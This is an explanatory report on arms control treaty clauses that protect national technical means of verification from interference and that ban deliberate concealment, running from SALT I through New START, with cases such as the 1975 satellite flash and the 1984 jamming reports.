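# Treaty protections for national technical means and bans on deliberate concealment

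## Satellite monitoring and the 1972 promises that protected it

Arms control treaties limit weapons that each party keeps on its own territory, so each party needs a way to check, or verify, that the other stays within the limits. From 1972 onward the United States and the Soviet Union, and later the United States and Russia, did much of this verification from a distance, with instruments that each side owned and ran, chiefly satellites, radars and radio receivers. Treaty drafters called these instruments "national technical means of verification", or NTM.

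Satellites and other national technical means (NTM) are of little use if the state under observation jams them, destroys them or hides what they are meant to detect. In two agreements of May 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union therefore each promised not to interfere with the other's NTM (the non-interference promise) and not to deliberately hide things in ways that would defeat them (the concealment ban). Most later nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow include both promises, with changes of wording. Recent draft agreements on artificial intelligence borrow them for the monitoring of AI chips and data centers.

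### Why checking stood in the way of agreement

The Soviet government would not let foreign inspectors into its missile bases to check limits by counting missiles. It agreed in principle to intrusive on-site verification around the Reykjavik summit of October 1986, fourteen years after the first missile agreements, according to an Aerospace Corporation account (2021). The Soviet refusal of inspections had already affected the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, where outsiders could detect them, but not underground.

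Aerial surveillance was no better. A state controls the airspace above its territory, so a foreign aircraft that enters without permission breaks international law. Soviet air defenses also made such flights dangerous. Al Majalla's *How Satellites Can Save Arms Control* recalls the best-known case, in 1960, when Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane flown by Gary Powers.

Satellites got around both obstacles, since no comparable rule closes outer space to a passing spacecraft. The first successful American photographic mission, part of the CORONA program, flew in August 1960, a few months after the loss of the U-2. According to the historian Dwayne Day's *Arms control and satellites* in The Space Review, the satellite photographed Soviet territory for about a day and dropped the film back to Earth in a capsule, and analysts in Washington might not see the pictures for several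 more days. CORONA covered huge areas but showed only large objects, such as buildings, submarines and aircraft. From 1963, a second type of satellite, GAMBIT, took close-up photographs of a few of the places CORONA had found.

Photographs are particularly good for counting missile silos. A silo is a large concrete shaft that takes a long time to build and never moves, so analysts who compare pictures over several months can see each new one appear and measure its opening. Analysts could also use GAMBIT's sharper images to estimate a missile's range or the load a bomber could carry. Photographs cannot show what is under a roof or how many warheads are under a missile's nose cone.

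Radars fill part of that gap. A radar that follows a test flight records the missile's speed and path, and can show how many objects separate from it and how sharply each one slows as it reenters the atmosphere. Radio receivers pick up telemetry, the measurements of its own performance that a missile transmits to engineers on the ground during a test flight. American ground stations around the edge of the Soviet Union, along with ships and aircraft under the flight path, intercepted these signals, which helped analysts work out what a missile could do. The two governments argued over telemetry for years and eventually wrote detailed rules for it.

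By the late 1960s American analysts trusted this evidence a great deal. An intelligence report of 1968 stated flatly that the Soviet Union had established no new complexes of intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs, land-based missiles that can reach the other superpower) in the past year. The analysts reasoned that CORONA would have photographed any that existed. In 1972 Richard Helms, the Director of Central Intelligence, called the photographic satellite "the primary means of verification for SALT", the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks that the two governments had opened in November 1969. Helms was speaking at a ceremony in CORONA's honor, which may have influenced his praise. The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), the secret agency that ran the satellites, was more guarded. It had an officer in the group that advised the American negotiators on verification, and a colleague noted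 that this officer needed to "temper the optimism" there.

An episode from October 1969 shows that the guarded view had good grounds. American officials were considering a ban on tests of MIRVs, clusters of warheads that one missile releases toward separate targets. A natural rule, forbidding any vehicle to release several objects in space, would also have covered American photographic satellites, which sent their film home in capsules. A new model, HEXAGON, was to carry four capsules. Colonel Lew Allen examined whether observers could tell a film capsule from a warhead by its time or place of release, drag, weight or propulsion, and concluded that none of these differed sharply enough to support a verifiable ban. The 1972 agreements, known collectively as SALT I, did not limit MIRVs. Verification was probably only part of the reason, since the United States was fitting MIRVs to its own missiles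 and led in numbers of warheads.

The negotiators mostly limited what a satellite could see. In the Interim Agreement on strategic offensive arms, each side agreed not to start building additional fixed ICBM launchers after July 1, 1972. An agreed statement also barred any significant enlargement of existing silos, which the two delegations took to mean more than 10 to 15 percent. The agreement gives no total for either side's land-based launchers. Each government relied on its own count of the other's silos, after a period in which the Soviet ICBM force had grown from around 1,000 to around 1,500, according to the State Department's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*. The agreement did not limit missiles on mobile launchers, which can move between photographs. The American delegation withdrew its proposal to ban them and stated for the record that it would regard their deployment as inconsistent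 with the agreement's objectives.

Satellites were not perfectly suited to monitoring the 1972 limits. The other 1972 agreement, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which restricted defenses against missiles, did prohibit mobile land-based systems. NRO planners estimated that, in the worst case, they would have to photograph built-up areas twice every six months to look for them. Together with other demands, that would have raised HEXAGON and GAMBIT flights from four to six a year each, at an extra cost of $96 million for HEXAGON and $48 million for GAMBIT.

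### A promise about satellites that neither side admitted to

Both governments had flown reconnaissance satellites for a decade, and the treaty depended on them, but neither government would officially discuss them. Members of Congress and the public wanted to know how the United States would detect violations, while the intelligence agencies wanted to keep that secret. In May 1969 Thomas Paine, the head of NASA, proposed an openly declared satellite system used only to verify arms agreements. It would have let each side challenge the other with evidence it could show, without exposing its secret satellites. The administration rejected the idea. According to The Space Review, the two governments instead avoided the problem with a phrase vague enough for both, and "national technical means" entered the treaties undefined. President Jimmy Carter publicly acknowledged American satellite reconnaissance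 only in October 1978.

When a round of the talks ended in Helsinki in December 1970, an American record of informal conversations noted a Soviet "desire to protect their own satellite capability". The same record describes an implied understanding that neither side would interfere with the other's national means or practice deliberate concealment that departed from its established construction practices. Both points reappear in the 1972 texts, along with the allowance for established practice.

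The two sides had reason to exchange promises because each had motives to break them. Reconnaissance satellites served war planning as well as treaty monitoring. *Hunting the Red Bear* (Elliott School of International Affairs, 2024) summarizes the work of historian Aaron Bateman, who places these satellites within an American effort to gain a technological edge over Soviet forces late in the Cold War, which spurred the development of weapons to track satellites. A Soviet general could reasonably see an American satellite as both a threat and a means of monitoring treaties.

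### The three paragraphs

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Interim Agreement and the ABM Treaty in Moscow on May 26, 1972. Article V of the Interim Agreement (printed in NTI's *SALT I*) and Article XII of the ABM Treaty (in the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library's *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems*, 1972) have the same three paragraphs, except for the name of the agreement.

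1. **Lawful use.** Each party "shall use" the NTM at its disposal to assure itself of compliance, in a manner consistent with "generally recognized principles of international law".
2. **Non-interference.** Each party undertakes not to interfere with the other's NTM "operating in accordance with paragraph 1".
3. **Concealment.** Each party undertakes not to use "deliberate concealment measures" that impede verification by NTM. This does not require changes in "current construction, assembly, conversion, or overhaul practices".

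The lawful-use paragraph has more effect than the others. By signing it, each government accepted that the other would watch its missile forces from outside, which neither had formally conceded before. It also limits the non-interference promise to instruments that a state uses lawfully and to check compliance. Using a satellite in orbit is lawful, but flying a U-2 over Soviet territory would not be, and neither agreement obliged the Soviet Union to let one pass. The paragraphs mention no particular instrument, so they apply equally to a camera in orbit, a radar on a ship and a radio receiver in a neighboring country, provided each is used lawfully.

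Neither text defines interference. The concealment paragraph is more detailed and more qualified. It bans only deliberate concealment that impedes verification of that particular agreement, so a state remains free to hide whatever the agreement does not limit. Its final sentence also exempts current practices, even those that obstruct observation. A shipyard that already fitted out submarines under a roof could continue to do so. How far the exemption extended and how anyone could prove that concealment was deliberate were long disputed.

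The paragraphs did not require either side to declare how many missiles it possessed, admit inspectors, or show the other what its satellites had photographed. The ABM Treaty provided for a Standing Consultative Commission (SCC) to address doubts about compliance. This confidential US-Soviet body also served the Interim Agreement and, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty at a Glance* (2020), met at least twice a year. There the two sides could raise ambiguous situations, volunteer information to clear them up, and discuss unintended interference with each other's NTM. If that failed, a party could withdraw on six months' notice, provided it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardized its "supreme interests".

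### The treaties that carry the clauses

The Interim Agreement was to last only five years, but later negotiators used its Article V as a model. The table lists the main agreements with clauses on NTM.

| Agreement | Dates | Article | Lawful use of NTM | Non-interference | Concealment ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I Interim Agreement | Signed May 26, 1972; in force October 3, 1972, for five years | V | Yes | Yes | Yes |
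| ABM Treaty | Signed May 26, 1972; in force October 3, 1972; ended June 13, 2002 | XII | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty | Signed July 3, 1974; in force December 11, 1990 | II | Yes | Yes | No |
| SALT II | Signed June 18, 1979; never in force | XV | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | Signed December 8, 1987; in force June 1, 1988; ended August 2, 2019 | XII | Yes | Yes | Yes, without the word "deliberate" |
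| START I | Signed July 31, 1991; in force December 5, 1994; expired December 5, 2009 | IX | Yes | Yes | Yes, without the word "deliberate" |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) | Opened for signature September 24, 1996; not in force | IV | Permitted, not required | Yes, with a reservation for sensitive sites | No general ban |
| New START | Signed April 8, 2010; in force February 5, 2011; expired February 5, 2026 | X | Yes | Yes | Yes, without the word "deliberate" |

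All eight contain the non-interference promise. Negotiators kept adjusting the concealment ban, and they omitted it from the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limits underground nuclear tests to a yield of 150 kilotons. FAS's *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* (1974) has the first two paragraphs of the 1972 formula but replaces the third with a duty to consult and answer inquiries. Negotiators probably left out the ban because underground tests are out of sight by design, and outsiders judge their size from the shock waves they send through the ground. A companion treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions, which the National Academies reproduce, combines the non-interference promise with access to the explosion sites, an early exception to the Soviet refusal to admit visitors.

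SALT II, in FAS's *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979), repeats the 1972 paragraphs almost unchanged and adds agreed statements on what concealment means and how the ban applies to missile tests. The INF Treaty made a bigger change by dropping the word "deliberate". The text held by the Reagan Library (1987) bans any concealment measures that impede verification, but allows normal cover for missiles during training, maintenance and operations in their deployment areas. An accuser no longer had to prove intent, but the treaty had to list the kinds of cover it permitted. START I, in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *START I Treaty*, takes the same approach, extending the ban to test ranges and exempting both cover at ICBM bases and shelters against the weather. New START, in NTI's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*, has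 nearly the same rule.

By then the INF Treaty had given each side the right to inspect the other's missile bases, and both START treaties kept inspections, but satellites were still needed. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, the United States and Russia still collected most of the information they needed through their own NTM, with declarations and visits as a supplement.

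The CTBT, which prohibits all nuclear explosions, differs from the other treaties because most of the world's states are parties and few of them own reconnaissance satellites. Its main evidence comes from an international network of more than 300 monitoring stations, which detected all six North Korean tests, according to VCDNP (2026). Under the text published by FAS, a state may also use its own NTM and rely on the results when it requests an on-site inspection, which needs the votes of at least 30 members of the treaty's Executive Council. States may not interfere with NTM, but this ban is "without prejudice" to their right to protect sensitive places unrelated to the treaty. A narrow rule against concealment bars a state from using its right to protect secrets to hide a violation during an inspection. On-site inspections cannot begin until the treaty enters into force, which requires ratification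 by 44 specific states. According to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026), the treaty had 179 parties in September 2026, but nine of those 44 states had not ratified it.

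## What counts as interference with monitoring

The eight treaties from the Interim Agreement to New START all protect national technical means from interference, but none lists the protected instruments or describes the forbidden acts. These gaps mattered little while both governments wanted the arrangement to work. They became important when American officials suspected a Soviet laser attack in 1975 and reported Soviet jamming in 1984. New START's expiry has raised the same questions.

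### Which instruments the promise covers

Gleason and Riesbeck (2020), in a paper for the Aerospace Corporation's policy center, give several reasons why negotiators left NTM undefined. A list of specific systems would have exposed secret sources and methods, and the next new sensor would have made it obsolete. Leaving the term undefined also helped deter cheating, since a government that does not know what its rival can see has more reason to keep to the limits.

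In *Principal Findings on the Capabilities of the United States* (1979), which examined whether American agencies could monitor SALT II, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence noted that the treaty "does not indicate what types of collection systems" count as national technical means. The committee still concluded that the treaty made monitoring easier, because without it the Soviet Union could hide its forces without restraint.

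The 1972 record singles out one kind of instrument, the phased-array radar, which steers its beam electronically. In an agreed statement of May 26, 1972, the two delegations restricted powerful radars of this type but exempted those that track objects in space or serve as NTM. The United States then built a phased-array radar on Shemya Island, at the western end of the Aleutians. Soviet officials suggested in 1975 that it was a forbidden missile-defense radar. A State Department report, reprinted in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979), described its uses as NTM, space tracking and early warning.

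For everything else, the lawful-use paragraph requires that the use be lawful and serve to check compliance. The phrase "national technical means" also requires that the instrument be technical and in some sense belong to the state that relies on it.

Photographic satellites are the easiest case, though the Soviet government took a long time to accept them. In 1962 it proposed a declaration at the United Nations that gathering intelligence by satellite was "incompatible with the objectives of mankind". According to Gleason and Riesbeck, the Soviet Union accepted satellite overflight for verification in the ABM Treaty but may never have accepted it for general intelligence. As late as 1979, a member of the Soviet Academy of Sciences' Institute of State and Law argued that overflight became unlawful once it went beyond treaty monitoring, so a satellite would be protected while observing a missile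 field but not a tank factory.

In practice, Gleason and Riesbeck write, the two governments treated the promise as a ban on interfering with any of the other's military and intelligence satellites, rather than dividing satellites up in this way. The promise is also vague enough to cover many kinds of spacecraft. Missile-warning satellites can qualify because they record the heat of test launches, which helps analysts judge what a missile can do. Even GPS satellites can qualify, since they carry sensors that detect the flash and radiation of a nuclear explosion.

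A listening post in a third country operates with the host government's permission, so it violates nobody's territory, and a radio receiver is plainly technical. Its purpose is harder to classify, because a post may record diplomats' telephone calls rather than the missile telemetry used to check treaty limits. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *Review of Unclassified Statement* (1984) contains a draft explanation for a member of Congress whose constituents thought American satellites could see everything. The draft gives photographic satellites and seismic detection systems as examples of national technical means (NTM), then separately mentions human sources and "listening posts which monitor some foreign communications" as further contributors. It was written for the general public and has no legal force, but it suggests that officials did not count every antenna as NTM.

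The promise would protect a qualifying post from jamming, but it is much less clear whether it would stop Moscow from pressing the host government to close the post. Article XII of the SALT II text did forbid circumventing the treaty "through any other state or states", which would presumably cover asking an ally to do the jamming.

The promise not to interfere with monitoring does not protect an aircraft inside the airspace of the country it is watching, so it would not have covered a U-2 over Soviet territory. American planes could still watch Soviet missile tests from international airspace, and jamming their instruments there would have raised a treaty question.

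A government that arrests a spy does not breach the ban on interfering with national technical means, even if the spy was reporting on treaty violations, because a human spy is not a technical means.

Computer intrusion is harder to classify. The software is technical, and a government owns and runs it. However, it works inside the other state's machines, usually on that state's territory and without its consent, so it resembles the U-2 more than the satellite. Governments also disagree about which intrusions international law forbids. Protecting intrusion would have the odd result that a ministry repairing a security flaw in its own network would be interfering with the other side's NTM. The nuclear treaties do not mention intrusion, and the more natural reading is that they leave it unprotected. An AI agreement could settle the question in its own text.

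Buying pictures from a commercial satellite company is lawful, but it is unclear whether the treaties protect the company's satellite. They protect the NTM "of the other Party", and a company's satellite serves many customers. But each party may use the means "at its disposal", which could include a private satellite under government contract. Gleason and Riesbeck lean toward this wider reading and suggest that even commercial communications satellites may count when they carry data from the CTBT's monitoring stations. They do not expect commercial satellites to replace government ones, whose images are far better, so the United States would lose less from interference with a commercial satellite than with one of its own.

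### Ways of disabling a sensor

Interference acts on the observer's instrument, as when a jammer drowns out a receiver. Encrypting a signal is concealment, because it changes the thing being observed: the receiver still works, but what it collects is unreadable. Writers at the time often conflated the two. James Hackett, in the Heritage Foundation's *Violating SALT* (1984), called both the jamming of satellites and the encryption of missile data interference with NTM.

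Destroying an instrument is the most obvious breach. In the 1979 report that the Senate Foreign Relations Committee printed, the State Department rejected the claim that Soviet work on anti-satellite weapons violated the non-interference promise. It argued that the Soviets were allowed to develop such weapons and forbidden only to use them against American NTM, which had not happened. On this reading, both governments could build weapons capable of destroying the satellites they had promised not to interfere with.

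**Blinding** overloads a camera or heat sensor with light. The effect may last seconds or ruin the detector, depending on the strength of the beam. Before they signed the promise, American officials requested a plan to shine a laser at one of their own CORONA satellites while its cameras were running, in a secret cable titled *Laser Illuminated Satellite Vehicle Photographic Experiment* (September 1971). They wanted to consider stronger illumination after the satellite had returned its second film capsule, when the beam might do damage without losing them any pictures. Lasers also have innocent uses, such as taking pictures of foreign spacecraft from the ground, but a laser fired for that purpose can still harm a camera that looks down at the Earth.

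**Jamming** fills a receiver with noise so that it loses the weaker signal it is trying to collect. The interference ends when the transmitter switches off and usually leaves no damage. The main evidence is therefore the recordings held by the state that owns the receiver, which it may not want to disclose.

**Crowding out** happens when a sensor can no longer do its work even though nobody has attacked it. A radio transmitter with a different purpose may occupy its frequency, debris may force a satellite out of its orbit, or another spacecraft may come so close that the operator has to move the satellite. The purpose of a close approach is hard to judge from outside. According to the Secure World Foundation (2025), the United States has tested close approaches for purposes such as inspection and satellite servicing. It has no acknowledged program to build a weapon that would attack from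 a nearby orbit, but it could use the same technology to build one fairly quickly.

The ABM Treaty sent questions of "unintended interference" to the Standing Consultative Commission (SCC). Article XVII of the SALT II text kept this rule and added unintended impeding of verification, so that the SCC could also discuss accidental concealment. This let a party report a problem without accusing the other of breaking the treaty.

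These clauses leave open whether accidental interference counts as a breach. The 1972 ban on concealment covers only "deliberate" measures, but the accompanying promise not to interfere omits that word, which suggests that accidents can breach it. The separate procedure for unintended interference suggests otherwise, since the drafters would have had little need for it if every accident were a violation. The most sensible reading is probably that a party owes an explanation for an accident and breaches the promise if it then lets the interference continue.

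### The flash of October 1975

On October 18, 1975, an American satellite watching for nuclear attack from 22,300 miles above the Indian Ocean detected a flash about 1,000 times brighter than the launch of a Soviet long-range missile. Its infrared sensors then blacked out. Some American intelligence and technical experts thought a Soviet laser might have blinded it on purpose, according to *US laser mirrors to Moscow*, a 1984 Christian Science Monitor article that reconstructed the event.

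The suspicion became public within two months, during an argument about whether the Soviet Union was cheating and whether the administration was covering it up. On December 8, Aviation Week (1975) published "Anti-Satellite Laser Use Suspected". The article was part of a special report on the SALT debate, which also carried a claim by Elmo Zumwalt, who had recently retired as head of the U.S. Navy, that Secretary of State Henry Kissinger was deliberately hiding Soviet violations.

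The US State Department's 1979 report instead attributed the events to several large fires that had started at breaks in Soviet natural gas pipelines. It found no questionable Soviet activity and no loss of monitoring capability. The explanation makes physical sense because warning satellites detect the heat of missile exhaust, and large gas fires also give off a great deal of heat.

The department had a motive to play the matter down, since the Carter administration was then asking the Senate to approve SALT II. But the explanation did not change under Reagan. By 1984 his administration was publicly accusing Moscow of treaty violations, yet officials still told The Christian Science Monitor that they did not suspect Soviet lasers. Other satellites had gone blind by then, one in late 1982, and officials attributed those cases to reflected sunlight.

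The accounts differ in one respect. The newspaper reported that the sensors blacked out, while the State Department wrote that the events had not affected American monitoring. Both could be true if the sensors recovered quickly or other satellites covered the gap.

The American government never raised the episode with Moscow as a compliance question, so the SCC had no dispute to resolve. The State Department nevertheless wrote that blinding missile-warning satellites with something like a laser could violate the ABM Treaty and the Interim Agreement, which implies that it regarded these satellites as protected NTM.

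### The jamming reports of 1984

In early June 1984 the Washington Times, citing unnamed government sources, reported that the Soviet Union was jamming the American satellites that picked up telemetry from its missile tests. A senior official backed the allegation, but no public explanation ever settled it. The Washington Times' *Pentagon refuses to deny report on Soviet jamming* (1984) records that on June 7 the Pentagon spokesman, Michael Burch, told reporters he was neither denying nor confirming the report because the information was classified.

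Two weeks later Richard Perle, the assistant secretary of defense for international security policy, went further. When members of the House Foreign Affairs Committee asked him about the jamming, he replied that there had been "activity of the kind that you suggest". Andrews (1984), in *Defense Aide Confirms U.S. Satellites Jammed*, reports that Perle described interference with satellites as one of several Soviet devices for denying information to the United States. Perle said it was only "possible" that the jamming violated the agreements.

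The unnamed sources, who supplied most of the detail, dated the jamming of the satellites to the months after Soviet forces shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007 in September 1983. They believed that Soviet engineers were using technical data that two Americans, Christopher Boyce and Andrew Daulton Lee, had sold to Moscow about the Rhyolite satellites. They also alleged that Soviet forces had earlier begun jamming three American radars that followed missile tests: Cobra Dane in the Aleutians, Cobra Judy on a ship and Cobra Ball on an aircraft.

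The sources' most important claim for the legal question was that the jamming occurred only during missile flight tests. If so, it was almost certainly deliberate. Perle confirmed the jamming in general terms but not its timing, and declined to elaborate after the hearing.

Perle also explained why a violation would be hard to prove. The agreements prohibited only interference with the collection of information relevant to them, not all interference with satellites. An accuser therefore had to show what the satellite was collecting when the jamming began and which treaty limit that information concerned. According to Perle, Soviet concealment made this harder because it obscured what the jamming was meant to protect.

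Another weakness in the legal case was that in 1984 only the ABM Treaty, which limited missile defenses, contained a non-interference promise that legally bound both sides. Telemetry from a long-range missile test reveals how many warheads the missile carries, which mattered for SALT II but much less for the ABM Treaty. Hackett of the Heritage Foundation cited Leonid Brezhnev's commitment to comply with SALT II, but that commitment was political, and the treaty was not in force.

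Secrecy made a public case even harder to make. To show that the Soviet Union had jammed a protected instrument, the United States would have had to describe a secret satellite and what it did. The Cobra Dane radar, on Shemya, would have been an easier example, since the State Department had publicly described it as a national technical means in 1979. But the Pentagon did not confirm the reports about the radars.

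The SCC was the natural place to resolve this privately. According to Everard's *Arms Control Discourse*, the first Reagan administration greatly reduced the commission's role, and public accusations of cheating made useful discussion there harder. In February 1985 the Soviet government formally protested American charges of treaty violations in general. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1985) reports that a Soviet government spokesman called them "unsubstantiated and groundless".

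Hackett also presented the alleged jamming as a reason for the Defense Department to go ahead with a test of its own anti-satellite weapon in space, due in November. The House of Representatives had voted on May 23 to stop such testing. Hackett's argument does not make the report false, and Perle's testimony is good evidence that some jamming took place. Its extent, its purpose and whether it broke a binding treaty remain unproven in public.

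### Whether space debris counts

Perle needed evidence of what Soviet jammers were aiming at. David Koplow, a law professor at Georgetown University, has proposed an argument that needs no such evidence. Koplow (2014), in *An Inference about Interference*, argues that new tests of anti-satellite weapons would already be illegal if they created debris, even without a treaty against such weapons. The reasoning has four steps:

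1. Arms control treaties protect NTM, which prominently include satellites.
2. The parties to these treaties have promised not to interfere with NTM.
3. A test that smashes a satellite adds a cloud of fragments to orbits that are already crowded.
4. Such a cloud will "sooner or later" interfere with an NTM satellite.

If all four hold, a party to such a treaty breaks its promise by carrying out the test. Koplow offers this as a creative reinterpretation of existing law, at a time when governments had failed to agree on new rules for space.

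The treaty texts support the first two steps, and there is good evidence for the third. The Federation of American Scientists' *Debris-Creating Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* attributes an outsized share of trackable debris to a few tests in which states destroyed their own satellites with missiles. The United States, Russia, China and India have all conducted such tests.

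The fourth step is the crucial one. A fragment that hits a reconnaissance satellite certainly interferes with it, and on a reasonable reading so does one that forces the operator to abandon an observation and move the satellite. But neither has happened on the day of the test, and perhaps neither will for years. A skeptic can reply that the treaties forbid interference but not creating a risk of it. Koplow's side can answer that a near-certain consequence is part of the act, as it would be if a state laid mines in a shipping lane and waited. This answer is stronger for high orbits, where fragments can remain for decades, than for very low ones, where most fall back to Earth fairly soon.

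Another objection to Koplow's argument concerns intent. The treaties refer "unintended interference" to a commission for discussion, and the American government has also tended to stress purpose. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Purposeful Interference* (2010), the 2010 national space policy treats "purposeful interference with space systems" as an infringement of a nation's rights. A state testing a weapon on its own satellite does not aim at anyone else's, but it chooses to cause the explosion and knows that fragments will follow, so "unintended" describes the case poorly. The word better fits a radio transmitter on the wrong frequency. On balance, the objection weakens Koplow's argument but does not defeat it.

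War is a bigger problem. Koplow's thesis concerns tests, but a state under attack would claim the right of self-defense, and O'Meara's *Self-defence in outer space* examines how that right applies to anti-satellite weapons. Monitoring satellites may also fail to meet the lawful-use condition in wartime. Gleason and Riesbeck suggest that governments might not consider interference illegitimate when satellites are finding and tracking targets in a crisis. The same photograph can be used to verify a treaty and to find a target, so the promise not to interfere is weakest when each side has most reason to attack the other's satellites.

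The argument also does not apply to states that never promised not to interfere with NTM. China and India are not parties to the bilateral treaties, and the CTBT, which has a non-interference clause, is not in force. If either country destroyed another satellite, the fragments could endanger American and Russian NTM, but the country would not have breached any of these agreements.

A nuclear weapon in orbit would strengthen the reasoning behind the fourth step, because its effects would reach many satellites at once. Russia launched the satellite Cosmos 2553 on February 5, 2022. According to *The Anti-Satellite Threat* (Babin, Gensler and Hathaway, 2025), the world learned in December 2024 that it carried a dummy warhead to test components for a nuclear anti-satellite weapon. Detonating a real warhead could destroy much of the satellite infrastructure that modern life depends on, and its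 owner could hardly claim not to have foreseen the damage to other states' NTM. Under the State Department's 1979 distinction, however, testing the components is not yet interference.

### Satellites after New START

Koplow's argument depends on a treaty being in force, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, has expired. In Breaking Defense's *US Missile Warning Sats Fair Game If No New START* (2019), Michael Gleason predicted that without the treaty there would not be "any prohibition on interference with NTMs" for the first time in 50 years.

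Gleason and Riesbeck argued the following year that, without a treaty, the threshold for interference in a crisis would fall even if the United States and Russia continued to leave each other's satellites alone. Military lawyers would no longer hold up operations by citing a treaty, and the two governments would lose a reason to talk regularly. China might also see less need for restraint. Gleason and Riesbeck considered a separate non-interference agreement feasible because it would only preserve a practice from the 1970s. If the Senate would not approve a treaty, a non-binding memorandum could take its place.

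Analysts repeated the warning after New START expired. Sean Wilson, a former director of international space policy at the White House, wrote in *A New Era*, a commentary for the Washington think tank CSIS, that the treaty's non-interference promise had expired with it. He worried that Russia might turn to destabilizing behavior in space as its civilian program declined. Instead of waiting for a new treaty, he recommended space security talks, above all with China, about destructive missile tests and interference with sensitive satellites.

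In *Nukes Without Limits* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026), Erin Dumbacher was more concerned about a false alarm. The non-interference promise had given each government some confidence that the other was not attacking its early-warning systems. Without it, Dumbacher wrote, analysts could suspect an attack is underway if a warning satellite goes blind. Dumbacher therefore listed renewing the promise among the priorities for talks with Russia.

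In 1975 a warning satellite was blinded, apparently by a burning pipeline, and some experts suspected an attack. The ABM Treaty's promise not to interfere with monitoring could not prevent the fire or the suspicion, but it gave American officials a reason to think a Soviet attack on the satellite less likely, and the treaty provided a confidential commission where they could have asked about it. Without such a promise, the same flash would be harder to interpret, particularly during a crisis.

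Some prohibition remains, however, under the Outer Space Treaty, which covers many more states than New START. It requires each party to act with "due regard" for the interests of the others and to consult before activities that could cause harmful interference. Gleason and Riesbeck acknowledge that many scholars think intentional interference with another state's satellite would violate this duty. They consider it much weaker than New START's explicit ban because the Outer Space Treaty sets out no procedure for resolving disputes.

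The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which Gleason and Riesbeck leave off their list of treaties with such clauses, contains a more precise obligation. Each side promises not to interfere with the NTM that the other uses to check the limit on underground tests. The treaty renews automatically every five years unless one party gives notice. Neither government appears to have done so, in which case the clause still binds both.

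How much the 1974 clause protects a satellite depends on the kind of interference. A satellite that photographs missile bases may also photograph a nuclear test site, and the Defense Intelligence Agency's 1984 draft listed photographic satellites among the means of monitoring both strategic weapons and underground tests. Destroying such a satellite or permanently ruining its cameras would arguably breach the clause, because it would also end the satellite's monitoring of the test site. Jamming a telemetry satellite for twenty minutes during a missile launch probably would not, because the lost data have no bearing on the size of underground explosions. Protection for missile-warning satellites is even less certain, because they have only a remote connection with the test limit.

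On this reading, Gleason's prediction was too broad for the most serious attacks but close to right for temporary ones, which are easier to carry out and harder to prove. The 1974 treaty requires the parties to answer inquiries, so an American government that lost a satellite could still demand an explanation from Moscow if it could connect the satellite with monitoring of the test limit.

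## What counts as deliberate concealment

A state can block a satellite's view without attacking the satellite, for example by putting a roof over what it wants to hide. To prove that this violates the 1972 ban on concealment, an accuser must identify a measure, show that the other side took it deliberately, and show that it impedes verification by NTM of something the agreement limits. If any of these elements is missing, the concealment is lawful. Much Soviet concealment in the 1970s, and some American concealment, lacked at least one of them.

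### What the ban leaves out

The ban protects only the evidence that a state's own instruments collect, so it does not cover ordinary secrecy. The Soviet government closed whole cities to foreigners and published almost nothing about its missiles, which hindered journalists and spies but did not obstruct satellites.

The Soviet side could learn a great deal about American forces without satellites. At a closed hearing in September 1979, Senator Frank Church asked how Moscow could know that 177 abandoned American missile launchers were still out of use. Sidney Graybeal, the American commissioner on the Standing Consultative Commission from 1973 to 1976, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that Soviet officials could use satellites, but could also read county property records or walk up to the silos. His successor, Robert Buchheim, agreed, but said the Soviets would never admit that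 a treaty provided for verification by reading Time magazine and would insist on national technical means.

The ban also does not cover weapons that the agreement does not limit. For example, hiding a new mobile missile under a net did not breach the Interim Agreement.

The concealment must also impede verification, though it need not prevent it. A net that analysts can see through arguably does not impede verification.

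The word "deliberate" is the hardest part of the ban to interpret. Every cover is put up intentionally, so the word must refer to the cover's purpose. A shipyard in the far north covers its hulls so that welders can work through the winter, and the same cover blocks a satellite's view. On a narrow reading, the ban applies only to covers that a government puts up to defeat observation. On a wider reading, it also applies to covers that a government builds for other reasons, knowing they will block the view. The 1972 texts do not specify which reading is correct, and satellite images cannot show why a cover was built.

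The vagueness was partly a choice. Graybeal told the senators that the American side had been smart not to define concealment too closely. The other side can design around precise limits, while general language leaves more room to challenge whatever turns up. General language also gives the accused more room to defend itself. A precise list would have revealed American sources and methods, the same worry that kept NTM undefined.

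### Why existing roofs could stay

Both governments needed the current-practices exemption because each already built missile submarines under cover, and the United States had put shelters over its missile silos during construction work since 1962. Without the exemption, each side would have had to uncover its shipyards or face an accusation of deliberate concealment as soon as the agreements took effect.

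The exemption also meant that the two sides had to establish only whether a practice was older than the agreement, without arguing about its purpose, such as why a shipyard from the 1950s had a roof. An accuser therefore needs a record of the other side's earlier practices. The United States had one because its analysts had followed Soviet concealment since the 1960s. Graybeal advised them to study both the "normal" Soviet practice and any "altered" one.

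The meaning of "the same practice" is less clear. It could mean using a particular roof at a particular yard, or a general habit of working under roofs, which a state could extend to new yards and bigger boats. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978), a critical study by a conservative think tank, described charges that canvas and planking covered large parts of the submarine facilities at Severomorsk, on the Kola Peninsula, and that similar covers had appeared at Khabarovsk in Siberia. The Soviet government answered that covering such work areas was standard practice and long predated the 1972 agreements.

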